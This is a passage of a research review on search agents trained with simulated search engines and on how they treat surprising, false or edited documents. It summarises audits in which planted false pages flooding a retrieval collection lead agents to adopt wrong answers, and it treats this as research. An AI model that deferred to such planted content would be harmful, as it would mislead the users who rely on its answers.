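The explanation is that the algorithm compares each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same puzzle, so it learns nothing from a group in which all attempts succeed or all fail. It can learn the switch only from a group in which at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run had a 50% chance of learning the switch if they expected about 35 such groups over the whole run. The chance was 10% with about 10 groups and 90% with about 80. More training could therefore allow a run to learn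 a rare switch. Of 20 runs with four or eight times the usual amount of training, 15 learned a switch that no run had learned before.

A rough calculation suggests that ZeroSearch provides enough such groups for final answers. Its run of 200 steps, with 64 questions each, produces 12,800 groups of five rollouts. By the earlier estimate, useful documents contradict the agent's answer in an average of 51 to 56 percent of searches, which is roughly 6,500 to 7,200 groups at one search per question. If one in a hundred of these groups contained a rollout that followed the document and won, there would be at least 65 successes. That is above the threshold of 35, although that threshold is specific to the puzzles.

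Firm false beliefs about intermediate facts are a harder case. A simulator that shares such a belief seldom contradicts it, and the agent may get the reward without correcting it. There could then be too few successful groups for the agent to learn from, and training might strengthen the belief. In this case, a closed loop could produce the stubbornness that the $s - a$ result is otherwise evidence against.

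The puzzles also give a reason to doubt that outcome. Most runs learned to switch tools for all nine tested obstacles or for none. In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool on a certain obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its tendency to switch there rose by 93 percentage points. A search agent that learns to accept corrections to final answers might likewise accept corrections to intermediate facts. But the largest of these models had only 85 million parameters, and they could tell a tool was wrong because their own actions failed. Doubting a document requires other skills, such as judging its source.

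### How simulator errors could enter the agent's weights

Agreement between agent and simulator could also grow during training. ZeroSearch excludes document tokens from the loss, so the agent does not learn to reproduce them directly. But agents usually restate what they have read. In the Novello run, the agent names Vincent Novello as the father in its reasoning before it searches for his birthplace. The agent generated those words, so training makes them more probable if the final answer is right. It would have done the same for a false name that the agent repeated from a simulated document.

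Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested a closely related process without search. They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, the largest with 30 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The models trained on 3,609 questions from TriviaQA or QuALITY, a collection of questions about stories and articles. For QuALITY, the models first learned the texts and then had to answer from memory.

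For each training question with a mixture of right and wrong attempts, Atmakuru and Goyal took one attempt that ended in the right answer and looked for a false claim in its reasoning. They used GPT-4.1-mini to find claims and check them against the story or web sources. False claims appeared in 27 to 55 percent of the reasoning sentences, depending on the model and the question set. The researchers made each selected false claim an option in a multiple-choice question and measured how much more often the model chose it at later points in training than it had just before generating it.

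The average increase was 4.83 percentage points. It occurred in all six models and averaged 5.66 points on QuALITY and 4.01 on TriviaQA. The increase was generally larger for harder questions, possibly because the algorithm gives more weight to a correct attempt when few others in its group succeed. For false claims from 1,000 questions the models did not train on, the increase was only 0.17 points.

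On TriviaQA, the models often proposed a false fact and then rejected it in the same chain of reasoning, but they memorized these facts about as strongly as those they never corrected, with a difference of at most 0.18 points for any model. The effect persisted after a second pass through the training questions. A penalty for drifting from the original model reduced it by only about half a point on QuALITY. When "None of the above" was an option, the models became 7.23 points less likely to choose it after training had reinforced the false claim.

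These results make the route from simulator to agent plausible, but they do not establish it. Choosing a false claim from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, although Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the claims became more probable as free text. The models neither received rewards for the held-out questions nor practiced them, so false claims from unrewarded attempts at the training questions would make a sharper comparison. The study's models also invented their own false claims, whereas a search agent would repeat claims from a document that it may not have believed.

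If the process works in search agents, it would affect intermediate facts most, because these often aren't checked against the answer key. The agent's beliefs would then move toward the simulator's, and the contradiction rate would fall during training even though the simulator never changed. Researchers could test this conjecture with the same multiple-choice method by comparing false claims that an agent restated before earning a reward with false claims that it read but did not repeat.

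## How trained agents treat real and surprising sources

Even if training rewards agreement, the habit does no harm unless it persists when the agent reads real documents. The fourth step of the closed-loop argument is that it does persist, so an agent trained on simulated search mishandles real sources that surprise it. The available studies mostly measure how often agents answer correctly with a real search engine or how easily false documents mislead them, which is related to this claim but doesn't test it directly.

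### Surprising, false and irrelevant documents

Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure that Vincent Novello was born in Genoa. A parish register that records his birth in London would be a surprising source, because it is reliable but the agent considers a London birth improbable. A web page that wrongly lists his birthplace as Vienna would be a false document, and a list of his compositions would be irrelevant.

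An agent can tell from the list's content that it is irrelevant, but it can't use content alone to distinguish the register from the Vienna page, because its prior makes both birthplaces improbable. It needs other evidence, such as who produced each document and whether an independent source agrees. An agent that rejects everything improbable would get a perfect score on a test that uses only false documents, but it would learn nothing from the register.

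A surprising source does not always justify a new answer, either. Suppose a document is 23 times as likely to make a claim if the claim is true as if it is false, the same likelihood ratio as the independent source in the earlier worked example. If the agent gave the claim a probability of 5 percent beforehand, reading the document should raise it to 55 percent. If the agent gave it 1 percent, the probability should rise to only 19 percent, and a careful agent would keep its answer while looking for a second source.

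### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would compare two agents that differ only in the source of their training documents. Both would start from the same model and train with the same questions, reward, algorithm and number of steps, but one would search with a simulator and the other with a real search engine.

The researcher would then ask both agents many questions without documents and keep those that both repeatedly get wrong in the same way. For each question, both agents would read a reliable document that gives the right answer and enough detail about its origin to justify a change of mind. The main result would be the share of false beliefs that each agent corrects. The researcher would also give the agents false documents on questions they consistently answer correctly, to measure how often each agent gives up a right answer.

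If the closed-loop worry is right, the simulator-trained agent will correct fewer of its false beliefs. If it also gives up fewer true beliefs, it has become more stubborn in general, but if it gives up just as many, it has become worse at telling good documents from bad. A further round should let the agents search freely, because an agent that resists correction might read the surprising document and then keep searching until it finds one that supports its original belief.

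Such a test would usually need only about 400 questions per agent to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but the researcher should repeat the training several times because two runs of the same design can produce different results.

Sun and colleagues have already trained agents that could be used to test how agents respond to reliable documents that contradict a known belief. They made seven versions of one three-billion-parameter Qwen agent that differ only in the search engine used in training, which was Google for one version and a simulator for each of the other six. But they scored these agents on ordinary question sets, where the Google-trained version averaged 32.8 percent and the others between 29.4 and 34.5 percent. They did not test responses to contradicting documents, and neither did Yang and colleagues or *DeepStress* in later audits.

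### Transfer to real search engines

Transfer scores are the most common evidence about agents trained on simulated search. With Google at test time, the seven-billion-parameter ZeroSearch agent built on the base Qwen model averaged 40.93 percent on seven question sets, compared with 39.51 percent for a Search-R1 agent trained with real search. Scores on six of the seven sets are multiples of 0.2 points, which is consistent with samples of 500 questions, and at that size chance alone could produce a 1.4-point gap. However, Sun and colleagues made the same comparison for six starting models, and ZeroSearch scored higher each time, by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

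Other teams found a less favorable picture when they tested seven-billion-parameter agents on the 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Comparison | Test engine | Scoring | ZeroSearch | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Google | Exact match | 40.9 | 39.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2018 Wikipedia | Judgment by a language model | 39.9 | 52.6 or 39.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | 2018 Wikipedia | Exact match | 35.1 | 38.4 |

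The two Search-R1 scores from Zhang and colleagues come from agents trained with different reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (52.63) and GRPO (39.70). ZeroSearch scored 39.87, almost 13 points below the PPO agent and about the same as the GRPO agent. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the simulator, because the choice of algorithm alone changes Search-R1's score by 13 points, and ZeroSearch uses a third algorithm, REINFORCE, by default. Search-R1 also learned to search on this copy of Wikipedia, while ZeroSearch's simulator imitates Google snippets.

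Scores in different rows are not comparable, because a judge model accepts answers that exact matching rejects. Even within Zhang and colleagues' tables, some figures for smaller ZeroSearch agents are identical to those Sun and colleagues published for tests with Google, so they seem to come from the older paper.

Fan and colleagues add a comparison based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, again with Google at test time. ZeroSearch scored higher than Search-R1 (41.5 versus 37.1 percent) when training started from the instruction-tuned version of the model, but lower (27.9 versus 40.4 percent) when it started from the base version. Any consistent effect of simulated training is smaller than the effects of the algorithm and the starting model.

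### Agents that learned from their own search results

Self-search is a harder case for transfer, because the agent has never seen a document it did not write. Fan and colleagues tested their agents by supplying results from Google or a local corpus in place of the search results the model would have written. The table gives average accuracy on six question sets, first with the model's own results and then with up to three real searches per question.

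| Starting model | Own results | Up to three real searches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 26.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 30.2 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 35.2 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.1 | 35.5 |

The larger Qwen agent gained 17.7 points, so real results must have corrected a wrong answer on at least that share of questions. Training on its own text clearly did not prevent this agent from accepting corrections. But many of the answers it changed were probably weak guesses, and the worry is that an agent won't correct its firm beliefs.

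The larger Llama agent lost 7.6 points when it used real search results instead of working without them. This suggests a damaged ability to use real sources, though not the kind of damage that the closed-loop argument predicts. An agent that ignored documents it disagreed with would have stayed near 43 percent, so the real results must have affected this agent's answers. On Natural Questions, its accuracy fell from 48.0 to 33.2 percent. The loss was also irregular, with accuracy at 41.6 percent with one real search and 40.2 percent when every search was real. Fan and colleagues suggest that the agent struggles with real results because they differ from the text it writes for itself.

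Another rule used real search for the first query and afterwards only when the model seemed uncertain. With this rule, the larger Llama agent reached 41.7 percent, slightly better than with real results throughout, while the larger Qwen agent dropped from 46.8 to 43.4 percent. Real search results were apparently more likely to hurt the Llama agent and to help the Qwen agent, although both had trained in the same closed loop.

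Models trained with majority voting instead of an answer key come closer to a closed epistemic loop. Fan and colleagues report that these models relied too much on their internal knowledge and adapted poorly to real search. They usually picked a candidate answer before searching to verify it, and they almost always stopped after one search.

Real search lowered these models' scores on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. The three-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 6.2 to 4.1 percent, and the Qwen model of the same size fell from 3.9 to 1.4 percent. Real search also lowered their scores on the six easier question sets, by 1.6 and 0.6 points respectively. The same two starting models had gained almost 7 points each from real search after self-search training with an answer key.

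That contrast suggests that the source of the reward matters more than the source of the documents, since the model wrote the documents in both cases. But the vote-trained models had practiced on the test questions, without seeing the answers, which raised the scores they got from memory and left less room for real search to improve them. A fair comparison would train both groups on the same questions and test them on new ones.

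### Why familiar questions hardly test surprise

Most of these scores come from questions about facts on Wikipedia, which modern models were trained on. *DeepStress* shows how much they remember. Its simulator writes a document for each query and can make every relevant document false. When it did, GPT-5-mini with medium reasoning effort still answered 60 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly, and all twelve tested systems got at least 10 percent right. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, accuracy fell almost to zero. The pattern was the same when the systems had no search tool.

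When an agent already knows the answer, an accurate document merely confirms it. When the agent has no real idea, the document replaces a guess. Only a firm false belief creates the conflict that the closed-loop worry is about, and the average score hides how the agent handles it. Let $f$ be the share of questions on which an agent holds a firm false belief that the search results would correct, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between two agents in how often they accept the correction. The difference in their average accuracy is then

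$$f \times \Delta$$

If $f$ is 5 percent and the simulator-trained agent accepts 20 percentage points fewer corrections, its average falls by 1 point. That drop would be indistinguishable from chance in a comparison like that of Sun and colleagues, but accepting so many fewer corrections would be a serious weakness in an agent that people consult about disputed or changing facts. The 5 percent is an assumption, since none of the transfer studies measured how many false beliefs their agents held.

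A direct test of how agents treat surprising sources needs questions that models confidently get wrong, and researchers have to select questions for that purpose. Harder questions do not necessarily meet this requirement. BrowseComp-Plus removes the advantage of memory, but an agent with no belief about a question cannot find its answer surprising.

### An audit with repeated false claims

Yang and colleagues tested a ZeroSearch agent and a Search-R1 agent on conflicting evidence. They used 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, each with a known Wikipedia passage that states the answer. A language model wrote short pages asserting a plausible wrong answer, and the researchers added one, three or eight paraphrased copies to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, leaving the original passage in place. They then measured how often each agent switched to the false answer on questions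 it had answered correctly without the false pages, a share they call deference.

Eight false copies overturned 58 to 73 percent of correct answers across seven released search agents and base models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows deference for four 7-billion-parameter models, and how often each retrieved the original passage when there were eight false copies.

| Model | Training documents | One copy | Three copies | Eight copies | Retrieved the original passage |
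|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 before search training | None | 41.9% | 57.2% | 58.8% | 7.1% |
| R1-Searcher | Real passages | 33.3% | 54.2% | 61.9% | 21.0% |
| Search-R1 | Real passages | 46.0% | 63.3% | 69.1% | 13.3% |
| ZeroSearch | Simulated results | 53.0% | 69.6% | 72.9% | 7.3% |

Of the seven released agents, ZeroSearch had the highest deference at every number of copies and retrieved the original passage least often. When the researchers prevented the engine from returning the same passage twice, ZeroSearch's deference exceeded Search-R1's by 10 to 15 points, compared with 4 to 7 points in the table.

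The difference suggests too much trust in documents rather than in memory. The reward model predicts this for an agent whose useful training documents were much more accurate than its own beliefs.

The evidence for an effect of simulation is weak. Search-R1 and ZeroSearch differ in rewards, algorithms and result format as well as in training documents. R1-Searcher and Search-R1 both learned from real passages, yet they differ by almost 13 points at one copy, more than Search-R1 and ZeroSearch differ in the table. Most of the weakness was also present before any search training. After eight copies, the untrained Qwen model gave up 59 percent of its correct answers, and Search-R1, which was trained on real Wikipedia text, gave up 69 percent. Simulation is therefore not the only possible cause, and probably not the main one.

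The audit also presents agents with documents that contradict each other, but it does not measure whether those documents contradict what the agent already believed. An agent that answered a question correctly may have known the answer or found it in the right passage. If it found the answer by searching, the false pages did not contradict anything it believed beforehand.

### Failing to find evidence and failing to use it

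False copies could mislead an agent by persuading it to disregard good evidence, or by keeping that evidence out of its sight. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, separates the two possibilities with a simple formula. Let $r$ be the probability that an agent finds evidence refuting a false claim before it answers, $\delta_1$ the probability that it gives the false answer anyway, and $\delta_0$ the probability that it does so when it has not found the refutation. The overall probability of the false answer is

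$$d = (1 - r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1$$

The audit by Yang and colleagues gives approximate values for the formula, if we count the original passage as the refutation. With eight false copies, the untrained seven-billion-parameter Qwen model retrieved that passage on 20.1 percent of the questions it had answered correctly before. It adopted the false answer in 30.8 percent of cases when it retrieved the passage and in 69.7 percent when it did not. The formula then gives an overall adoption rate of about 62 percent, mostly from cases where the model did not retrieve the passage.

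The copies of the false claim do harm by filling the top search results. Search-R1 usually stops searching once a passage states an answer, so the copies reduced its average number of searches from 2.49 to about 1.9. Eight copies of a true claim, worded identically except for the answer, reduced the number by the same amount. The agent was reacting to a direct answer and could not tell from the wording whether it was true.

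Agents that reached the original passage mostly resisted the false claim. They deferred to it 25 to 34 percent of the time when there were eight copies, no more often than when there was one. This is mildly reassuring about surprising sources, because it suggests that these models can still give a single good document more weight than several bad ones. But the result may make the agents look better than they are, because they probably reached the passage more often on easier questions, where they might have resisted the copies anyway.

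Yang and colleagues' experiment with forced searching supports that caution. They made Search-R1 search at least three times before it answered. It then retrieved the original passage on 29.5 percent of all questions instead of 14.0 percent, but its deference fell only from 64.4 to 55.5 percent. The agent used some of its extra searches to confirm the false answer, and it sometimes followed the majority of pages even after retrieving the right one.

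In one of their examples, the question is who wrote the song sung by the performer of "The Story". The correct answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the false pages name his twin brother, Tim. Search-R1 reads those pages, searches for "Tim Hanseroth", finds that he writes songs for the singer Brandi Carlile, and gives his name as the answer. Almost any biography of Tim Hanseroth would have seemed to confirm that answer, whereas a search for the song itself could have exposed the mistake. The belief that the agent sought to confirm came from a document, not from its own weights, so an agent can seek confirmation even without a strong prior.

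### Strong agents and a single false page

Such failures also occur in models with more than a few billion parameters. *DRNOISE* tested general-purpose models on 100 tasks in which no single document states the true answer. In one task, the agent must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered three shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to the same company, one through directories and schedules and the other through payments and gate logs. The benchmark adds one ordinary-looking article that names a different company.

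| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |

The last column covers only tasks that the model had solved without the false page. Since the answers depend on records written for the benchmark, the models had no relevant prior that the false page could confirm. They preferred the page because it stated an answer directly, while the true answer took several steps to work out. Agents often retrieve the true records but do not check the direct claim against them. The benchmark's name for this failure is verification inertia. Prompting the models to verify their answers reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

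The form of a surprising source may therefore matter as much as its content. An agent might accept an official page that states an unexpected answer in one sentence. But if the same answer has to be worked out from a table and a footnote, the agent may prefer a less reliable page that states a different answer directly. A study that tested only plainly stated surprises would miss this weakness. The benchmark's tasks are deliberately lopsided, though. Elsewhere, a page that states an answer directly is often right, and checking every such answer against the underlying records would be very slow.

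### Passages edited to state a new answer

Researchers had studied conflicts between models' beliefs and documents for several years before these audits. Yang and colleagues cite *ClashEval*, a 2024 paper by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou that measures how models weigh their prior beliefs against external evidence. *DRNOISE* points out that studies of this kind generally give the model a fixed set of documents. A search agent also decides which documents to look for and when to stop.

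In one condition of their audit, Yang and colleagues let agents search freely but edited the Wikipedia passage that states the answer. The edited passage contradicted common knowledge by stating a plausible alternative, which they counted as correct. For an agent that knows the original fact, this passage resembles a surprising source, because it comes from an apparently reliable encyclopedia but says something that the agent's prior makes improbable.

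The researchers used two sets of questions and had a different language model edit the passages for each set. With intact passages, Search-R1 gave the original answer to 24.1 percent of the questions in one set and 28.5 percent in the other. After the edits, it gave the new answer to 15.0 and 19.3 percent, which is 62 and 68 percent as often. The corresponding figures for the Qwen model without search training are 48 and 54 percent. Training on real documents thus seems to have made the agent somewhat more likely to report what a passage says.

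Some of the shortfall may come from conflicting evidence rather than stubbornness. Other Wikipedia passages can still give the original answer, and an agent that finds both versions has good reason to prefer the familiar one. The researchers also did not ask the agents what they believed before searching. They report that agents trained with their own method sometimes declined to answer when an edited passage conflicted with the agents' prior, which is more cautious than falling back on memory.

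The published results for this condition do not include ZeroSearch. Adding it would approximate the direct test and take little extra work, since the edited passages and the agent already exist. If ZeroSearch adopted the new answers much less often than Search-R1, relative to its accuracy with intact passages, that would be the first sign of the predicted tendency to keep its own answers when documents contradict them. The opposite result would strengthen the evidence that it relies on documents too much.

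### Whether agents notice an unreliable source

To treat a surprising source well, an agent has to consider how reliable it is. *DeepStress* tests this by varying how trustworthy documents appear while keeping their content accurate. The untrustworthy-looking versions have addresses from a list of fake and misleading websites, and are often written in a style that almost caricatures bad sources. Twelve systems answered 200 questions from each of two collections under these conditions.

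Search-R1 answered 78 to 80 percent of questions correctly however trustworthy the documents looked, and it did not decline to answer more often when they looked untrustworthy. By contrast, GPT-5-mini with low reasoning effort declined to answer 22.5 percent of questions when all sources looked untrustworthy, up from 14.0 percent. With high effort, it kept searching and reached its limit of 100 searches on 62.7 percent of questions, up from 32.0 percent.

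Search-R1's insensitivity to sources did no harm in this experiment because the documents were accurate. But an agent that ignores a fake news site's address will probably also ignore an official register's. It then has to choose between an improbable truth and an improbable falsehood using some other cue, such as which one appears first or most often. *DeepStress* attributes the brittleness of agents like Search-R1 to narrow rewards. That is plausible, since a reward for the final answer gives no credit for judging sources, but the GPT models are also larger and differ in many other ways.

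Agents had more trouble with false documents than with irrelevant ones. DR-Tulu, an eight-billion-parameter agent for writing research reports, answered 33.8 percent of questions wrongly when every document was irrelevant and 59.1 percent when every document was false. SpiqaDR, a three-billion-parameter agent, declined to answer 38.0 percent of questions when the documents were irrelevant and 15.2 percent when they were false. ZeroSearch's published noisy samples mostly resemble the irrelevant documents, so training on them would probably do little to prepare an agent for false ones.

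ZeroSearch was not among the twelve systems. Search-R1 trained on real Wikipedia passages and either became or remained indifferent to the apparent quality of its sources. Those passages all came from one encyclopedia, so it had no differences between publishers to learn from. A simulator that writes every snippet in the same clipped style has the same limitation.

### Reliance on memory without simulated search

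If the direct test found that a simulator-trained agent relied too much on its memory, the simulator would be only one possible cause, because training on real documents can also reward answering from memory. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked 9,000 training questions against the 2018 copy of Wikipedia and found that it lacked the annotated evidence for 3,321 of them. An agent trained with the Search-R1 method still answered 1,697 of those 3,321 questions correctly in at least one attempt.

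For 831 of these questions, every attempt succeeded, so the algorithm had no difference to learn from. The agent had both right and wrong attempts on the other 866, almost 10 percent of the training set. On those, training may have strengthened whatever led the agent to answer correctly without the evidence. That was probably its memory, though another passage might have supported the answer in a few cases. When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents to the collection, training on the expanded collection improved average accuracy by 2 to 6 points across four methods. The benefit almost vanished when they trained only on questions that both collections could answer.

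Gaps in a real collection can also lead an agent to rely on its memory, as a closed loop is supposed to do. A simulator with the answer key can avoid this problem by supplying the answer even when the real collection lacks the supporting document. The result of a direct comparison would therefore depend on the quality of the real collection as well as on the simulator.

Small models also tend to guess even before they are trained with simulated search. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, found that small Qwen models search less often than large ones, despite knowing less. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on the successful runs of a 32-billion-parameter teacher still made only 1.89 searches per question, compared with the teacher's 3.02. Some of the teacher's runs relied on facts that only the teacher remembered, so copying them taught the small model to answer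 without searching.

In this study, as in the audit of repeated claims, much of the problem was finding evidence. Liu and colleagues gave the small model the evidence that the large model had retrieved for 926 questions, all of which the large model had answered correctly. The small model then answered 74.7 percent of them correctly. It could usually use evidence that it had not had to find, but these documents were chosen because they had already led a larger model to the right answer, and the study does not show how many of them contradicted the small model's beliefs.

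## Training designs that let sources disagree with the agent

A developer can try to make any of the four steps in the closed-loop argument false while keeping training cheap. Some designs put outside information into the documents. Others make memory useless, or change the correct answer whenever the source changes. Most of the developers wanted more accurate search agents and were not studying whether sources agree with the agent, so their results give only indirect evidence about how agents respond to surprising sources.

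### Invented people and places

The third step of the argument does not hold for SearchGym, a collection of invented people and places that Zhang and colleagues built. The agent has no beliefs about these subjects, so it cannot learn to use agreement with its beliefs as a cue, and it gets almost no reward for answering from memory.

Zhang and colleagues start from a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are people, cities and organizations and whose links are the relations between them. A program fills in the graph using fixed rules, such as that each city lies in one country. A language model then writes a page for each of the roughly 3,600 nodes from its attributes and links. The main facts therefore come from the graph rather than from the model, which also weakens the first step. To ensure that an agent can find every fact, Zhang and colleagues generate 15 search queries for each link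 and keep the link only if at least five retrieve the right page. The 41,000 questions follow chains of 1 to 12 of the remaining links.

A seven-billion-parameter Qwen agent trained in this world averaged 55.7 percent on nine sets of real questions. ASearcher, which started from the same model but trained on the live web, averaged 50.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues report this lead as an average relative margin of 10.6 percent. About a third of the lead comes from xbench-DeepSearch, a test of open-ended research on which the agents scored 49 and 32 percent. On GAIA, a similar test, the lead is four questions out of 103.

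Invented facts may also explain only part of SearchGym's margin over ASearcher. SearchGym's agent reads short snippets before choosing which pages to open, and it trains on simple questions before hard ones. Removing both features lowered its average over four equally weighted groups of tests from 52.1 to 47.0 percent. ASearcher's published scores average 45.1 percent when weighted the same way.

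*PhantomEnvironments* isolates the effect of invented facts better. Rules generate its worlds, and no language model writes the documents. The researchers trained each of four models twice, once on 55,000 questions about invented people and once on 55,000 questions about real Wikipedia articles, with the same algorithm and retrieval method. They tested the models on two matched question sets, one with real names and facts and one with invented replacements. An agent that benefits from memory scores higher on the real set. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, this gap was 8 points before training, 11 after training on Wikipedia and zero after training in the invented worlds.

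The effect varies between models. In the published scores, the advantage also disappeared for a larger Qwen model, but it only fell from 4.8 to 3.8 points for a Llama model and rose from 7.0 to 8.4 for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Training on Wikipedia still gave better results on questions about the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The smaller Qwen model averaged 56.7 percent on these questions after training on Wikipedia and 52.2 percent after training in the invented worlds.

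Training in invented worlds can also teach agents bad habits. When *PhantomEnvironments* added conditions to its questions, such as a friend "whose hobby is reading", agents learned to submit the whole question as a single query, because the rare details led straight to the right page. They then did worse on real questions that they had to break into parts.

A more basic limitation of invented worlds is that the agent has no prior beliefs about them for documents to confirm or contradict. It can learn to rely on documents in general, but it gets no practice at weighing a document against something it firmly believes.

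### Fictional worlds with controlled search results

*Qwen-AgentWorld* adds control over what each search returns. The Qwen Team built 1,000 fictional environments, each around a database with 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. One of them ranks the smartphones of 2029, using real brand names and invented phone models. The answer keys come from queries to the database. During training, the simulator writes search results that fit these facts. Its instructions are to hint at the answer in the snippets without giving it in full, so the agent has to open pages or search again.

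The test was WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent fills in a table with facts from the real web. The main score compares individual cells with a reference table. A 35-billion-parameter model scored 34.0 percent before training. Within the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in the fictional worlds reached 50.3 percent, compared with 45.6 percent for the same model trained with a live search engine.

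This lead of 4.7 points does not establish that fictional worlds are better than the live web. The winning condition combined invented facts with snippets that withheld the answer, and the Qwen Team did not test the two separately. The two runs must also have used different questions, since no real page can answer a question about an invented phone. Training a much larger agent, with 397 billion parameters, in the fictional worlds raised its score only from 70.1 to 74.0 percent.

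The agents' behavior differed more clearly than their scores. Both agents cut their searches from about five to three and a half per task. The agent in the fictional worlds went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0, while the agent on the live web dropped to 1.5 because real snippets often contained enough to answer. Opening pages should help an agent judge surprising sources, since a full page is more likely to give the author, date and evidence behind a claim. It is also slower, and an agent may keep doing it when a snippet would have been enough.

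Other tests in *Qwen-AgentWorld* suggest that controlling the simulator matters. For agents that operate software tools, training with an uncontrolled simulator lowered the score on one test from 32.4 to 31.5 percent, while adding instructions about errors and withheld results raised it to 36.1 percent. The Qwen Team has no such comparison for search, where it used controlled results from the start.

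Fictional worlds also reduce the risk that false claims about the real world enter the agent's weights. Reinforcing a false claim about an invented person does little harm, because nobody will ask about that person. The protection is weaker for worlds that contain real names, because an agent could learn to associate a real phone maker with a sales record that the simulator made up.

### Edited evidence

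Yang and colleagues' method, EchoSpec, trains agents on the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. It keeps real subjects but edits the collection for some rollouts, so that the right response depends on what the collection contains. The Rewrite condition uses edited passages like those in their audit and treats the new answer as correct. If a passage now said that Vincent Novello was born in Vienna, an agent that answered "London" from memory would be marked wrong. The Delete condition hides the passage and any related ones that give the answer, and the agent should decline to answer. Other conditions add copies of the original passage, or short pages that repeat a true or false claim.

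These edits break the third step directly, because relying on agreement now costs reward. The main rewards are:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, with the primary passage retrieved | 1 |
| Right answer, without the primary passage | 0.25 |
| Declining when the evidence has been deleted | 1 |
| Declining when an answer is available | 0 |
| Wrong answer, or any answer when the evidence has been deleted | −0.1 |

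Once the agent has retrieved the primary passage, the threshold for answering is $\lambda/(1 + \lambda)$, as given earlier, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this is $0.1/1.1$, or about 9 percent. If an answer is available but the agent has not found the passage, a right answer earns only 0.25, so the threshold rises to $0.1/0.35$, or about 29 percent.

An agent that has found nothing often cannot tell whether it searched badly or the evidence is gone. Let $d$ be the probability that the evidence is gone. Even if the agent's answer is certain to be right when the evidence is available, answering has an expected reward of only $0.25(1 - d) - 0.1d$, while declining has an expected reward of $d$. Declining is better once $d$ exceeds about 19 percent. The reward can teach an agent to withhold things it knows when it cannot find a source for them. That is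 a sensible rule for a research assistant, but it can also make the agent decline easy questions it could have answered correctly.

The rewards alone did not produce the intended behavior because agents rarely searched past the false copies, which left reinforcement learning few successes to strengthen. Yang and colleagues therefore gave a 32-billion-parameter model a hint naming the articles to look for and had it produce example runs. They kept the 3,582 successful runs, removed the hint and fine-tuned the agent on them before reinforcement learning. They also added a bonus of up to 0.45 for retrieving the primary passage and the articles that lead to it, regardless of the agent's answer.

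When the collection contained eight false copies, the trained seven-billion-parameter Qwen agent adopted the false answer in 28.9 percent of cases, compared with 58.8 percent for the untrained model and 67.7 percent after ordinary exact-match training on the same questions. The rate was 30.4 percent for a smaller Qwen agent and 30.6 percent for an eight-billion-parameter Llama agent. Without the example runs, deference was 69.4 percent. Removing the penalty for wrong answers barely changed deference, but it cut refusals in the Delete condition from 37.6 to 20.6 percent.

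Part of the improvement depends on familiar wording. For the seven-billion-parameter agent, deference was 19.0 percent when the model that wrote the training pages also wrote the false test pages, and 38.8 percent when a different model wrote them. The two tests also used different questions, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

The Rewrite results are weaker but more relevant to surprising sources. EchoSpec's Qwen agent gave the edited answer to 13.5 percent of questions in one test set and 16.9 percent in the other. With the original passages, it had answered 25.9 and 28.6 percent correctly, so it gave the edited answers 52 and 59 percent as often as the original ones. Those ratios are only slightly better than the untrained model's 48 and 54 percent, and worse than Search-R1's 62 and 68 percent. Rewrite made up a tenth of the altered collections in reinforcement learning,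 so a larger share might work better.

Deleting the evidence also had a limited effect. The Qwen agent declined to answer 37.6 percent of questions when the evidence was deleted and 27.8 percent when it was present. On seven ordinary question sets, it answered 34.9 percent of questions correctly, compared with 38.4 percent for Search-R1, although a larger share of the answers it gave were correct.

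A design like this has to give the agent both versions of the same question. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes what can otherwise go wrong when models are trained to answer if a text contains enough information and to decline if it does not. When the two kinds of example came from different question datasets, the models appeared to use the dataset as a cue for whether to answer. EchoSpec avoids this by running each question on both the original collection and an altered one.

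Edited evidence would also work with a simulator. For a random share of questions, a developer could replace the answer key with a plausible alternative in both the simulator's prompt and the reward. Useful documents would then contradict even the agent's true beliefs, and following them would earn the reward. However, this could teach the agent to accept any claim on a single authoritative-looking page, even if someone has tampered with the page.

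### Grounding the simulator in real text

ZeroSearch gives its simulator the correct final answer but not the intermediate facts that lead to it. Grounding the simulator, by giving it real documents to write from, breaks the first step of the loop because outside information can then inform those facts as well as the answer.

*DeepStress* already does this for testing. When its simulator is supposed to write an accurate document, the prompt includes the Wikipedia paragraphs that support the answer to a HotpotQA question. HotpotQA is one of ZeroSearch's two training datasets, so a developer could use the same paragraphs in training with little extra work. A simulator given a paragraph on the Novello family could take the name of Clara's father from it instead of making one up.

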